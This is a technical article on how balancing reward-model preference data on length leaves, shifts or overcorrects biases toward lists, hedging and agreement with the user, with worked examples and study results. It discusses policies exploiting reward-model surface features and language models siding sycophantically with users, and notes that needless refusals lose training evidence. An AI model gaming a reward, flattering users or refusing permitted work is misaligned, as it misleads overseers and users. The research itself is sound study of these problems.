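# Bias that remains or shifts in reward models after preference data are balanced on one surface feature

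## Reward models, surface features and balancing on length

A reward model is a neural network that gives responses numerical scores. Developers train it to predict which of two responses people, or an AI judge standing in for them, would prefer. They then use its scores to shape the responses of another language model, the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training adjusts the policy so that its responses score higher. In best-of-N selection, the policy stays the same, but it produces N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Both procedures make features that raise the score more common, including features that don't make a response better.

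Some of those features concern form or manner and can change while the content stays the same. Length is the most familiar of these surface features; others include bulleted lists, a confident tone, citations and agreement with the user. A reward model's sensitivity to a surface feature is how much its score changes when only that feature changes. To reduce sensitivity to length, developers often balance the training data so that the longer of two responses is preferred no more often than the shorter. But length tends to occur with the other features, and balancing on length alone doesn't determine how those features will affect the model's scores.

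### How a reward model learns to score length

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair holds two responses to one prompt, with the label "chosen" on one and "rejected" on the other. The labels may come from paid annotators, from votes on a website or from another model. Most reward models turn them into scores through the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking items from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

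P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% probability. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

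Nothing in this loss refers to content. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, used preference data from the AI company Anthropic in which the chosen response was longer in 58% of test pairs. A model that ignored the text and always scored the longer response 0.32 points higher would give that response a 58% chance of winning, which matches the overall rate in the data. Its loss would be slightly lower than that of blind guessing, at 0.680 compared with 0.693. Zhao and colleagues point out that ranking by length alone gets every pair right in which the chosen response is longer.

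Trained models rely on length much more than this toy model does. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the length imbalance in three preference datasets and the behaviour of reward models trained on them. The longer response was chosen in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (answers to open-ended questions, with human labels), 59.6% in a set of technical questions with labels from upvotes, and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogues. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for the technical questions and 0.67 for RLCD. WebGPT had the smallest imbalance but the strongest correlation, so how often the longer response is chosen is a poor guide to what the model will learn.

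To find out why, Singhal and colleagues recorded the score gap between the two responses in each training pair at every epoch. On most pairs the gap stayed near zero, which suggests that the models learned little from them. When the gap was large, the models usually scored the longer response higher, whether or not it was the chosen one. The researchers suggest that a small set of easy, length-biased examples may dominate training. This evidence is correlational, but it gives a reason to expect that balancing how often the longer and shorter responses are chosen will not always remove the length bias.

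Correlated features also make the reward function hard to identify. If the long responses in a dataset nearly always contain lists, a bonus for length, a bonus for lists and any mixture of the two fit the labels about equally well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions fit the same comparisons, and that more data of the same kind does not determine which is right.

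### Three ways of balancing on length

Balancing starts with the length difference in each pair, which is the length of the chosen response minus the length of the rejected one. Suppose the chosen response is 20 to 29 tokens longer in 500 pairs and 20 to 29 tokens shorter in 400 pairs (a token is a word or part of a word).

A developer can drop 100 of the 500 pairs at random. Singhal and colleagues balanced their data this way, in bins of 10, until the distribution of length differences was symmetric around zero. This shrinks the dataset, and the reward model loses whatever else it could have learned from the discarded pairs.

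Reweighting keeps every pair but changes how much each one counts. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) defines the weighted loss as Σρⱼℓⱼ / Σρⱼ, where ℓⱼ is the Bradley-Terry loss on pair j and ρⱼ is its weight. In the example, a weight of 0.8 on each of the 500 pairs restores the balance. A weight of zero is the same as dropping the pair. If one side of a bin is nearly empty, its few pairs need very large weights, and the model may learn their peculiarities.

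The remaining option is to add pairs in which the shorter response wins, or pairs that otherwise break the link between length and quality. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generate counterfactual pairs to separate content quality from verbosity. Singhal and colleagues used a cruder method, in which they relabelled a rejected response as chosen and paired it with a response to a different prompt. This method does not target length, but it weakened the correlation with length in their preliminary tests. Added pairs also introduce regularities of their own. For example, if a language model writes all the short winning answers, its style becomes a new cue.

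Balancing preference data on length requires first checking whether the preferred responses are longer or shorter. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) describes two alignment datasets, built with the language models Phi-3 and Llama 3. The preferred responses were generally shorter than the others in the Phi-3 data, but longer in the Llama 3 data. A correction that assumed preferred responses are longer would have worsened the imbalance in the Phi-3 data.

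The strictness of the balancing criterion also matters. Comparing average lengths is the weakest check. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports means of 956 characters for chosen and 940 for rejected responses in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, a gap of about three words. Yet Zhao and colleagues found their 58% imbalance in a version of the same dataset. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) uses a somewhat better rule, splitting the pairs by whether the chosen response is shorter than the rejected one or at least as long, then sampling from both groups. Even if the two groups are equal in size, a reward model can still learn a length bias. If half the chosen responses are 200 words longer than the rejected ones and the other half are 10 words shorter, a small bonus per word still lowers the total loss, because it reduces the loss on the first half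 far more than it raises it on the second.

Symmetry within bins closes that loophole. Every pair then has a mirror image, so no bonus that depends only on the difference in length can improve the fit, apart from small differences inside a bin. But a model can still use length in other ways. Suppose that in half the pairs the chosen response has 120 words and the rejected one has 100, and in the other half the chosen response has 300 words and the rejected one has 320. The differences are symmetric, yet a model that scores responses by their closeness to 200 words gets every pair right. Something like this could happen in practice, since Zhao and colleagues found a nonlinear relation between length and score in ordinary reward models. Scores rose steeply with length for short responses, flattened for longer ones and in some cases dipped at the end. Binning on both lengths, and separately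 for each type of prompt, would catch such patterns but leave far fewer pairs in each bin.

All these methods change the training pairs, whereas a length penalty changes the loss or subtracts from a trained model's score. Much of the published evidence on bias shifting to other features comes from penalties and similar corrections, so applying it to balanced data requires care.

### Residual bias, shifted bias and overcorrection

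Suppose a user asks how to keep a basil plant alive indoors. One answer is 160 words long and ends in a bulleted list. The other gives the same advice in 60 words of plain prose. Assume the two are equally good, and that the reward model's score is the sum of contributions from content, length and lists. The invented figures below show how much higher the long answer scores than the short one before balancing and in three possible outcomes afterwards.

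| | From 100 extra words | From the list | Total lead | Predicted chance that the long answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before balancing | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.9 | 71% |
| Residual bias | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.5 | 62% |
| Shifted bias | 0 | +0.9 | +0.9 | 71% |
| Overcorrection | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 43% |

Residual bias is unwanted sensitivity that existed before balancing and remains afterwards. The sensitivity can be to length itself, as with the remaining 0.2, or to a feature that nobody balanced, as with the unchanged 0.3 for the list.

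Shifted bias occurs when balancing creates or increases unwanted sensitivity to another feature. In the table, the list's contribution rises from 0.3 to 0.9, a shift of 0.6. The long answer's total lead is unchanged, so a developer who looked only at this pair would conclude that balancing had done nothing, although it had removed the sensitivity to length and tripled the sensitivity to lists. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs a third answer, such as the long one with its list turned back into prose.

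Overcorrection reverses the original bias. The model now scores the long answer lower because of its length, and the harm is clear when the two answers differ in quality. If the long answer were right and the short one wrong, and the model added 0.2 for the right content, the short wrong answer would still score 0.1 higher. Wang and colleagues produced such a reversal in a single untuned run, with weights that went well past balance. The model became more accurate when the correct answer was the plainer one than when it was the longer or more heavily formatted one.

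These outcomes can also occur together and hide one another. If the reward model subtracts 0.6 for the extra words and adds 0.6 for the list, the lead is zero, and balancing appears to have worked on this pair.

### Two meanings of "shift"

The shifted bias in the table is a change in the reward model, which gives lists more weight after training on the balanced data. This can happen when lists still correlate with the chosen response after length no longer does. Training can then assign to lists part of the weight it used to assign to length. Lamparth and colleagues review work that found the same pattern in ordinary supervised learning, where suppressing one cue shifts a model's reliance to the next.

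People also speak of a shift when the reward model's other weights stay exactly as they were and only the policy's behaviour changes. Lamparth and colleagues give a clean case. Over a fixed set of responses, they approximate the score by a weighted sum of features, and then subtract the length term:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − g · length(x, y),

where x is the prompt, y the response and g the fitted weight on length. On that set of responses the new weight on length is zero, and they prove that the weight on every other feature is unchanged. A policy that optimises r′ can still end up somewhere new.

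In best-of-N selection, for example, suppose the score includes 0.6 points per 100 words and 0.3 points for a list, and the candidates are a plain 260-word answer and a 100-word answer with a list. The plain answer wins, 1.56 to 0.9. If length is removed from the score, the answer with the list wins, 0.3 to 0. The weight on lists is 0.3 in both cases, but it determines the outcome only when length is not scored.

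Correlations between features also matter in reinforcement learning. The usual objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting policy π₀, and the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the features follow a joint normal distribution under π₀, removing a weight g on length changes the average of any other feature by −g/β times that feature's covariance with length. Features that usually accompany short responses therefore become more common, and those that accompany long ones become rarer, even though their own weights haven't changed. Hedging adds words, so confident phrasing could plausibly become more common. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy against a fixed reward model with a length penalty, the policy's stated confidence rose.

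A developer can detect a change in the reward model's weights by comparing its scores on suitable fixed responses before and after balancing. This comparison may miss a change in what the policy exploits, so the developer also has to look at what the policy writes. Both kinds of change can happen in the same project because balancing involves retraining. Terminology also varies. Lamparth and colleagues use "overcorrection" only for cases where the policy's true quality falls without any drift towards another unwanted feature, whereas the definition above concerns the reward model's scores.

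### Why length is partly legitimate

Some prompts, such as a request to explain photosynthesis for an exam, call for a longer answer than others, such as a request for the capital of Peru. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier remedies lowered the accuracy of reward models because they neglected the legitimate influence of length. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary of that paper's experiments, balancing the data more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

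For example, 2,112 of the 74,508 preference pairs that Wang and colleagues analysed contrast a full answer, labelled chosen, with a refusal less than half as long. Of these, 1,955 come from a part of the data in which the prompts sound suspicious but are harmless. A real answer to such a prompt is naturally longer than a one-line refusal. Dropping or down-weighting these pairs to balance length also removes much of the evidence that needless refusals are bad.

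A drop in accuracy after balancing can reflect less reliance on length rather than a loss of understanding. Zhao and colleagues argue this about their own correction, which lowered accuracy on pairs with a longer chosen response and raised it on the rest. Part of the earlier accuracy came from favoring longer responses, a shortcut that helps on a test set where the longer response wins 58% of the time. Overall accuracy cannot distinguish the two explanations, because it falls both when a model stops relying on length and when it stops rewarding thoroughness.

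A reward model that scored content perfectly could still show a positive correlation between length and score, because longer real responses often contain more content. Zero correlation is therefore not obviously the right target. A more defensible aim is that adding words without adding content should not raise the score. Testing this means varying length while holding content fixed, and it is hard to add a hundred words to an answer without also changing what it says.

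## What balancing on length does to the other features in the data

Dropping or reweighting a preference pair to balance length also changes how much its lists, hedges and citations count in training. A developer can work out part of this effect before training by counting the surface features in each response and tabulating which differences between paired responses tend to occur together.

### Counting features in every pair

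A short script can count words. It can also count list items, bold phrases and headings, which are marked with fixed symbols in Markdown, the notation that chat interfaces turn into formatted text. Finding citations takes search patterns for links, bracketed numbers and author names. A list of words and phrases catches common hedges such as "probably" and "I'm not certain", but also produces some false matches. Agreement with the user depends on what the user said, so judging it usually takes a human reader or a language model.

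*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports such a count for 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the open preference collection that Wang and colleagues reweighted. The study measured length in tokens and recorded list-style formatting as present or absent. When exactly one of the two responses had list-style formatting, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

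Each of these rates describes a single feature, so the 65.5% combines any preference for lists with preferences for whatever tends to accompany them, including extra words. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that features in training data often occur together with other, uncontrolled factors. To separate lists from length, the developer has to cross-tabulate the two, counting how often the chosen response was longer with a list, longer without one, shorter with one and shorter without one. Pairs in which both responses have a list, or neither does, belong in a separate row because they are informative only about length.

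The crossed table shows how often the longer response is also the one with the list, which doesn't depend on the labels. It also shows which response wins in each combination. The most informative pairs are the ones where the shorter response has the list. Without them, a regression can separate a preference for length from a preference for lists only under stronger assumptions, for example that extra length counts as much in pairs that match on lists as in pairs that don't.

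It also matters whether the script records totals or rates. If a writer hedges at a constant rate, a 400-word response will contain about four times as many hedges as a 100-word one. Counting hedges per 100 words removes most of this link with length. A reward model could respond to either the total or the rate, so it's worth tabulating both.

### Measured links between length and other features

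Lists and headings usually make a response longer, but some unwanted features are more common in short responses. Lamparth and colleagues found an example in 14,375 open-ended responses by eight language models to posts from r/AITA, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. They used only posts where the forum's users had judged the poster to be at fault. After controlling for the model and the prompt, responses that a language-model judge classified as endorsing the poster were 124.5 characters, or about 20 words, shorter than the others (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0 characters).

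Length balancing usually lowers the weight of pairs in which the longer response wins. If short responses in a preference dataset also tend to side with the user, balancing will make agreement more common among the weighted winners. The r/AITA figures make this plausible but don't establish it, because they come from model outputs with no preference labels, on posts where siding with the user was the wrong answer by the forum's standard. The link between length and agreement also depended on how the researchers measured agreement. When they asked the models separately for a binary verdict, the difference in length was 15.0 characters, with an interval that just included zero.

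Hedging works in the opposite direction. "The bridge opened in 1932" has five words, and "I believe the bridge opened in 1932, but I'm not certain of the year" has fourteen. Lamparth and colleagues are concerned that length penalties discourage hedging. The same concern applies to balanced data if the pairs that lose weight are often the ones in which a careful answer beat a blunt one. The developer can check this in the crossed table.

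Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by having visitors vote between two models' responses, faces a similar problem because a model can gain votes through its style. Its operators adjust for this with a regression they call style control, which fits coefficients for length and Markdown features together. The length coefficient then describes the effect of extra length when the formatting is the same, and the formatting coefficients describe the effect of formatting at equal length. A developer can run the same kind of regression on a preference dataset, and can do the arithmetic by hand if there are only two features.

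### A worked example with lists

This example uses 1,000 invented pairs. In each pair, one response is longer, and exactly one contains a list. In a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these pairs, a response's score is the sum of a bonus for being longer, w(length), and a bonus for having the list, w(list). The first response's score minus the second's is the log-odds that the first wins, which is the natural logarithm of its wins divided by its losses.

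In 700 pairs the longer response has the list. It wins 450 of them and loses 250, so its log-odds are ln(450/250) = 0.59, and both bonuses count in its favour. In the remaining 300 pairs the shorter response has the list. Each side wins 150, so the log-odds are zero and the bonuses cancel out. Hence

w(length) + w(list) = 0.59 and w(length) − w(list) = 0,

which gives 0.29 for each weight.

The longer response wins 600 of the 1,000 pairs. To balance the data, the developer gives each of those 600 pairs a weight of 2/3 and leaves the others at 1.

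| | Before balancing | After balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response longer, with the list | 450 | 300 |
| Chosen response longer, without the list | 150 | 100 |
| Chosen response shorter, with the list | 150 | 150 |
| Chosen response shorter, without the list | 250 | 250 |
| Share won by the longer response | 60% | 50% |
| Share won by the response with the list | 60% | 56.3% |
| Fitted length weight | 0.29 | −0.11 |
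| Fitted list weight | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The two log-odds are now ln(300/250) = 0.18 and ln(100/150) = −0.41. Solving the equations again gives the same list weight as before, but the length weight is now negative. The model therefore has residual bias towards lists and an overcorrection on length, even though the longer response wins exactly half the weighted pairs.

Balancing overcorrects because the longer responses were winning partly for their length and partly for the lists they usually contained. Their 600-to-400 lead corresponds to log-odds of 0.41, and balancing takes all of that off the length weight, although length accounted for only 0.29 and lists for the rest. A weight of about 0.75 on the 600 pairs, instead of 2/3, would have brought the length weight to zero. The longer response would then still win 53% of the weighted pairs, so a developer checking for an even split would conclude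 that the data still needed balancing.

Real data would make these weights less certain. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of each original weight is about 0.07, mostly because only 300 pairs have the list in the shorter response. A remaining length weight of 0.1 or −0.1 would be hard to tell from zero in a dataset of this size.

### A correlation that appears after balancing

If the counts were instead 400, 200, 100 and 300, the longer response would still have the list in 700 pairs and still win 600 of the 1,000, so the developer would apply the same weight of 2/3.

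| | Before balancing | After balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response longer, with the list | 400 | 266.7 |
| Chosen response longer, without the list | 200 | 133.3 |
| Chosen response shorter, with the list | 100 | 100 |
| Chosen response shorter, without the list | 300 | 300 |
| Share won by the longer response | 60% | 50% |
| Share won by the response with the list | 50% | 45.8% |
| Fitted length weight | 0.49 | 0.08 |
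| Fitted list weight | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The fitted weight shows that the annotators disliked lists even before balancing. Responses with lists still won exactly half the time because their extra length offset this dislike. After balancing on length, they win 45.8% of the weighted pairs, so balancing exposed an existing bias against lists rather than creating one.

The length weight also behaves differently, staying slightly positive at 0.08. The dislike of lists had lowered the longer responses' win rate to 60%, which understated the preference for length, so the correction based on that rate was too small.

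Before balancing, the two datasets have the same overall preference for the longer response and the same correlation between length and lists. But one favours lists and the other penalises them. Balancing overcorrects length in the dataset that favours lists and undercorrects it in the other. The developer could not have predicted which error would occur from the length counts and the correlation alone.

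### Why only the length weight moves

The list weight stays put in both tables for a general reason. Let d be the length of response A minus the length of response B, and let Δz be the difference between them in all the other features. Suppose the log-odds that A wins are

g(d) + v · Δz,

where g is the effect of the length difference and v contains the weights on the other features. Balancing gives weight ρ(d) to a pair whose chosen response is longer by d, with negative values of d for chosen responses that are shorter. A pair with length difference d therefore counts ρ(d) times if A wins and ρ(−d) times if B wins. This multiplies the odds that A wins by ρ(d)/ρ(−d), so the new log-odds are

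g(d) + ln[ρ(d)/ρ(−d)] + v · Δz.

The added term depends only on d, so a model that can represent it will put it into the length part of the score and leave v unchanged. In the tables, the term is ln(2/3) = −0.41 whenever A is the longer response, which lowers the length weight from 0.29 to −0.11 and from 0.49 to 0.08. Apart from sampling noise, dropping pairs at random within each length bin has the same effect, because keeping two thirds of the pairs is equivalent to weighting them all by 2/3.

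So in this model, balancing on length can't create shifted bias or remove any bias towards lists or citations. This assumes that the features add up without interacting, that the model includes every feature that matters, and that the weights given to pairs depend only on the length difference. If the developer also drops pairs with poor formatting, for example, the list weight can change.

A reward model scores each response separately, so it can't represent every possible correction to the length difference. Suppose a prompt has responses of 100, 200 and 300 words. A uniform weight of 2/3 requires subtracting 0.41 from the score of the longer response in any pair. If the 200-word response scores 0.41 less than the 100-word one, and the 300-word response scores 0.41 less again, then the gap between the 100-word and 300-word responses is 0.81, twice what the weighted data require. No score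 based on length alone fits all three comparisons. The model may then partly correct the misfit by using features that track the size of the length gap, such as the number of list items.

Weights that change smoothly with the length difference avoid this problem. If the original effect is k points per word, giving each pair a weight of exp(−kd/2), where d is the chosen response's length minus the rejected one's, subtracts exactly kd from the log-odds. A score that is linear in length can represent that change. However, pairs with a large difference in length get very large or very small weights.

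### Where a trained reward model departs from the arithmetic

A neural network learns some cues sooner than others, and training may stop before it has learned them all. Suppose a network trained on the first dataset learns only the easiest cue, and that this cue is length. Before balancing, it gives the longer response a bonus of 0.41, the log-odds of its overall win rate, and ignores lists. After balancing, length alone no longer predicts which response wins. Responses with lists still win 56.3% of the weighted pairs, so the network's weight on lists rises from 0 to 0.25, even though the full regression gives lists the same weight before and after balancing. This shift in the model's bias comes from the learning process. Wang and colleagues likewise treat a reward model's bias as depending jointly on the training distribution and how the network learns from it.

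Singhal and colleagues' suggestion about easy, length-biased examples would fit this account, but they didn't test whether a network starts relying on lists after those examples are down-weighted.

Dropping pairs also changes the mix of prompts. Suppose half of 1,000 pairs answer how-to requests, where the longer response wins 400 times out of 500, and half answer simple factual questions, where it wins 200 times out of 500. Keeping two thirds of the pairs that the longer response wins leaves 400 wins for longer responses and 400 for shorter ones. How-to requests now make up 46% of the data, and the longer response still wins 73% of them, compared with 31% of the factual questions. A network that recognises the type of prompt can learn to favour length for one type and penalise it for the other. If annotators like lists in how-to answers and dislike them elsewhere, the new mix also changes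 the average preference for lists. The refusal pairs that Wang and colleagues traced are a real example of a small class of prompts having a large effect.

Some developers may prefer to keep every prompt and have a language model rewrite the responses to equal length, but rewriting also changes other features. The model may cut hedges and sources first when it shortens an answer. If it rewrites chosen and rejected responses at different rates, its style also becomes a cue to which response was chosen, as it can with added pairs.

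The extra training pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues built show how this can happen, although they were correcting for several features besides length. They kept each original chosen response and paired it with a version of the rejected response that GPT-4o had rewritten to exaggerate one unwanted feature. Because only the rejected responses were rewritten, a reward model could reduce its loss by giving lower scores to GPT-4o's general style as well as to the unwanted feature. The researchers mixed in pairs from Chatbot Arena to limit such effects. Their tests used a different design, in which both versions of a response had been through the rewriter.

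### Evidence from image classifiers

In image classification, researchers have studied more directly than in reward modelling what happens to one cue when the data are balanced on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset in which a network has to tell city cars from country cars. Each picture also contains two other cues, the background and a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each cue matches the type of car in 95% of the training images, independently of the other, so a network can do well by using either cue.

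One method they tested balances the data by subsampling, so that matching and mismatching images are equally common for a given cue. The table shows accuracy on four kinds of test, calculated from the gaps they report.

| Training data | Same mix as the original data | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
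| Balanced on background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Balanced on object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |

Balancing on one cue protected the network against that cue but made it perform much worse when only the other cue was misleading. Li and colleagues compare this to a game of Whac-A-Mole and conclude that correcting one shortcut amplifies reliance on the other. Several other methods that used labels for a single cue produced the same pattern, including one that reweights groups of images during training.

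*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a different explanation that fits the arithmetic of the worked examples. In an additive logistic model, making one cue uninformative sets its weight to zero and leaves the weights on the other cues unchanged. Accuracy can still fall on images where another cue misleads, because the corrected cue no longer helps offset it. The worst accuracy over all combinations of misleading cues stays the same or improves.

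The UrbanCars figures partly support this account. After balancing on background, accuracy with a misleading object is almost the same whether the background helps (56.2%) or misleads (56.8%), as expected if the network now ignores the background. Both figures are also about midway between the unbalanced network's accuracy with a helpful background and with a misleading one, so loss of support could explain the whole drop.

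It explains the other row less well. After balancing on the object, accuracy with a misleading background is 32.9%, close to the unbalanced network's 28.4% when both cues were misleading. If the weight on the background had stayed the same, removing the object's influence should have left accuracy nearer the middle. The network may therefore have come to rely more on the background. Subsampling complicates the comparison. When only 5% of images mismatch, equalising the groups leaves about a tenth of the data, and a network trained on fewer examples may learn the shape of cars less well, although the loss of data is equally large in both rows.

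The order in which the network learned the cues may explain the asymmetry. When Li and colleagues followed ordinary training, the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images after one epoch, and the second object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were a little over 70%. The background was the easier cue, and its influence seems to have grown after the data were balanced on the object. This timing affected correction methods that use a partly trained network to decide which examples to emphasise. One such method increased the gap for the object when its reference network was trained for one epoch, and the gap for the background when it was trained for two.

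Alavi tested the additive account on networks that distinguished cats from dogs in images with four artificial cues, including a coloured tint and a border. Each cue matched the label 95% of the time until edits randomised it. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 percentage points when an edit neutralised a helpful cue while another cue was still misleading. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. Contrary to one prediction, accuracy also fell by 8.5 points on images whose only misleading cues had already been neutralised, apparently because the remaining cues had been correcting the network's occasional errors in recognising the animal itself.

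These experiments edited the images instead of reweighting them, so they don't directly test what balancing does. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and Alavi states that AI tools helped develop the theory and draft the proofs, although simulations of the model agree closely with the theorems. How several shortcuts interact in language models is less clear. *MiMu* (2025) proposes a way to reduce several shortcuts at once in transformers, the type of network most reward models use, but leaves the effect of their interactions to future work.

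Something similar to loss of support happens in preference data. Suppose a right answer in long plain prose is compared with a wrong answer in a short list, and the reward model adds 0.2 for being right. With the weights from the first worked example, the right answer scores 0.2 higher before balancing, because the bonuses for length and lists cancel out. After balancing it scores 0.2 lower, because its length now costs it 0.11 and the wrong answer still gets the 0.29 bonus for the list. The chance that the right answer is preferred drops from 55% to 45%. A developer who tests only on pairs like this will see the bias towards lists appear to grow. To find out whether the list weight has grown, the developer also has to test on responses of equal length.

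### How far balancing can go

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing can't remove every misleading correlation from language data. In their example of four training phrases, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the two-word combinations, and it will then get "not very good" wrong.

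A combination of features can likewise still predict the preferred response after length is balanced. Suppose that in 400 pairs both responses contain lists, and the longer one wins 300 times. In another 400 pairs neither response contains a list, and the longer one wins 100 times. The longer response wins half of the 800 pairs, and the presence of a list never distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one. Yet a model that picks the longer response when both have lists and the shorter one when neither does will get 75% of the pairs right without using the content.

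Schwartz and Stanovsky show that also balancing combinations of features, the obvious remedy, eventually leaves nothing to learn from the data. The words that make up a correct answer are features too, so if every combination of features up to the length of the longest text is equally common with every label, no combination helps predict the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes the misleading correlations and keeps enough of the useful ones.

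They also doubt that removing all such correlations is desirable, because people rely on default assumptions when they lack context. Length is partly legitimate as a criterion, so a reward model could plausibly use it as a default. Flattery is harder to defend, because the paper makes an exception for social biases, which developers have good reason to keep a model from learning, and agreeing with the user's mistakes arguably belongs in the same category.

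Schwartz and Stanovsky say that partial balancing can still remove some misleading correlations and improve generalisation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the wider literature, warns that a model which passes a test for one known shortcut may have switched to another that nobody has identified.

Alavi's theory suggests that complete balance is not always necessary for correct classification. In the additive model, a classifier gets every combination of misleading cues right as long as the weight on the real content exceeds the sum of the weights on the remaining shortcuts. By that standard, a reward model that gives 0.9 points for a correct answer could keep a list weight of 0.29 and a citation weight of 0.2 and still rank right answers above wrong ones. But when two answers are equally good, the one with a list still scores 0.29 higher,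 so training a policy on those scores still rewards adding lists.

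## What remained after preference data were balanced on length

The additive arithmetic predicts that balancing on length will change the length weight, perhaps too much, and leave the other weights unchanged. Three studies retrained reward models on adjusted preference data. Singhal and colleagues and Bu and colleagues dropped pairs until the length differences were symmetric, and Wang and colleagues reweighted pairs, in one run by length alone. Each compared the new model with one trained on the original data, so the studies give direct evidence about balancing, unlike the work on length penalties. But they mostly measured length, and none reported sensitivity to lists, citations or confident wording separately.

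### Three datasets, three outcomes

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 7B, an open language model from Meta, on about 18,000 pairs from WebGPT, 100,000 from Stack (the technical questions with labels from upvotes) and 40,000 from RLCD. They then balanced each dataset on length in bins of ten tokens and trained a second model on the remaining pairs. The correlations below are again between length and score among eight responses to the same prompt.

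| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT the correlation almost disappeared, but so did most of the model's ability to predict preferences. With about 1,600 test pairs, its 52.6% accuracy is only two standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing, and it is below the 55.7% achieved on this dataset by always choosing the longer response. The near-zero correlation is poor evidence of a corrected model, since a model that had learned nothing would also have a correlation of about zero.

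Balancing worked better on Stack. The correlation again fell to about zero, and the reward model's accuracy of 61.9% on 10,000 test pairs was far above chance. Singhal and colleagues then trained a policy against this reward model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Its answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting policy and 257 for a policy trained on the ordinary reward model. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, preferred the new policy's answers to those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model 57% of the time.

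The answers shrank by 27% from their starting length, more than a correlation of −0.09 suggested. The reward model may have penalized length itself, which would be overcorrection, or it may have favoured some other feature that is more common in short answers. The annotators liked the shorter answers, so the shortening did no obvious harm.

On RLCD, the policy trained on the balanced reward model averaged 82 tokens, versus 59 for the starting policy and 94 for the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. Annotators preferred the balanced policy to the ordinary one only 44% of the time. The paper gives no policy result for balanced WebGPT. Another of its tables uses a dash for runs in which the reward failed to rise, and such a failure would not be surprising here because the reward model performed close to chance.

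Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated annotators may themselves favour length. A policy they trained on a reward that depended only on length beat the starting policy on RLCD 64% of the time, about as often as the ordinary policy did (63%). But the annotators didn't judge by length alone. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting policy gave even longer answers, at 117 tokens, which won only 52% of the time. A preference for length may explain some of the balanced policy's losses on RLCD, but probably not all of them.

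These results can't show whether any bias shifted to formatting. The paper includes three Stack answers from before ordinary PPO and three from after it. All six are numbered lists, but only two, both from after PPO, have bold headings. Three answers from each stage are too few to establish a change, but counting the same features in the balanced policy's answers would have taken little work.

### Why the correlation survived on RLCD

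A language model wrote both responses in each RLCD pair under different instructions, for example with a request for unhelpful output added to the prompt for the rejected one. The label therefore records which instruction the model had, not anyone's judgement of the text.

Responses written to be helpful probably engage with the question and offer detail, while those written to be unhelpful deflect. Balancing on length leaves these differences in place, and a reward model can still learn them. If the more forthcoming of a policy's eight responses also tend to be longer, score and length will correlate even when the reward model gives length no weight. On this account, some of the 0.62 correlation is legitimate, and some may come from features nobody balanced.

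The bins may also have been too coarse. RLCD responses average 45 tokens, so a ten-token bin spans 22% of a typical response, compared with 6% on WebGPT and 4% on Stack. Within a bin that wide, chosen responses can still be systematically longer than rejected ones. Symmetric length differences also don't rule out patterns in absolute length, and Zhao and colleagues found that scores rose most steeply with length among short responses.

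Singhal and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the model learns to rely on length from a small number of easy pairs. When they removed the RLCD pairs on which the reward model had stayed uncertain and trained on the rest, the model's confidence followed much the same pattern as before. They take this as a sign that something intrinsic to the remaining pairs tends to produce the correlation. In another run, they kept roughly half of the data, choosing pairs on which the model had low confidence. This lowered the RLCD correlation to 0.57, slightly further than balancing did. Accuracy fell to 77.2%, a smaller drop than with balancing.

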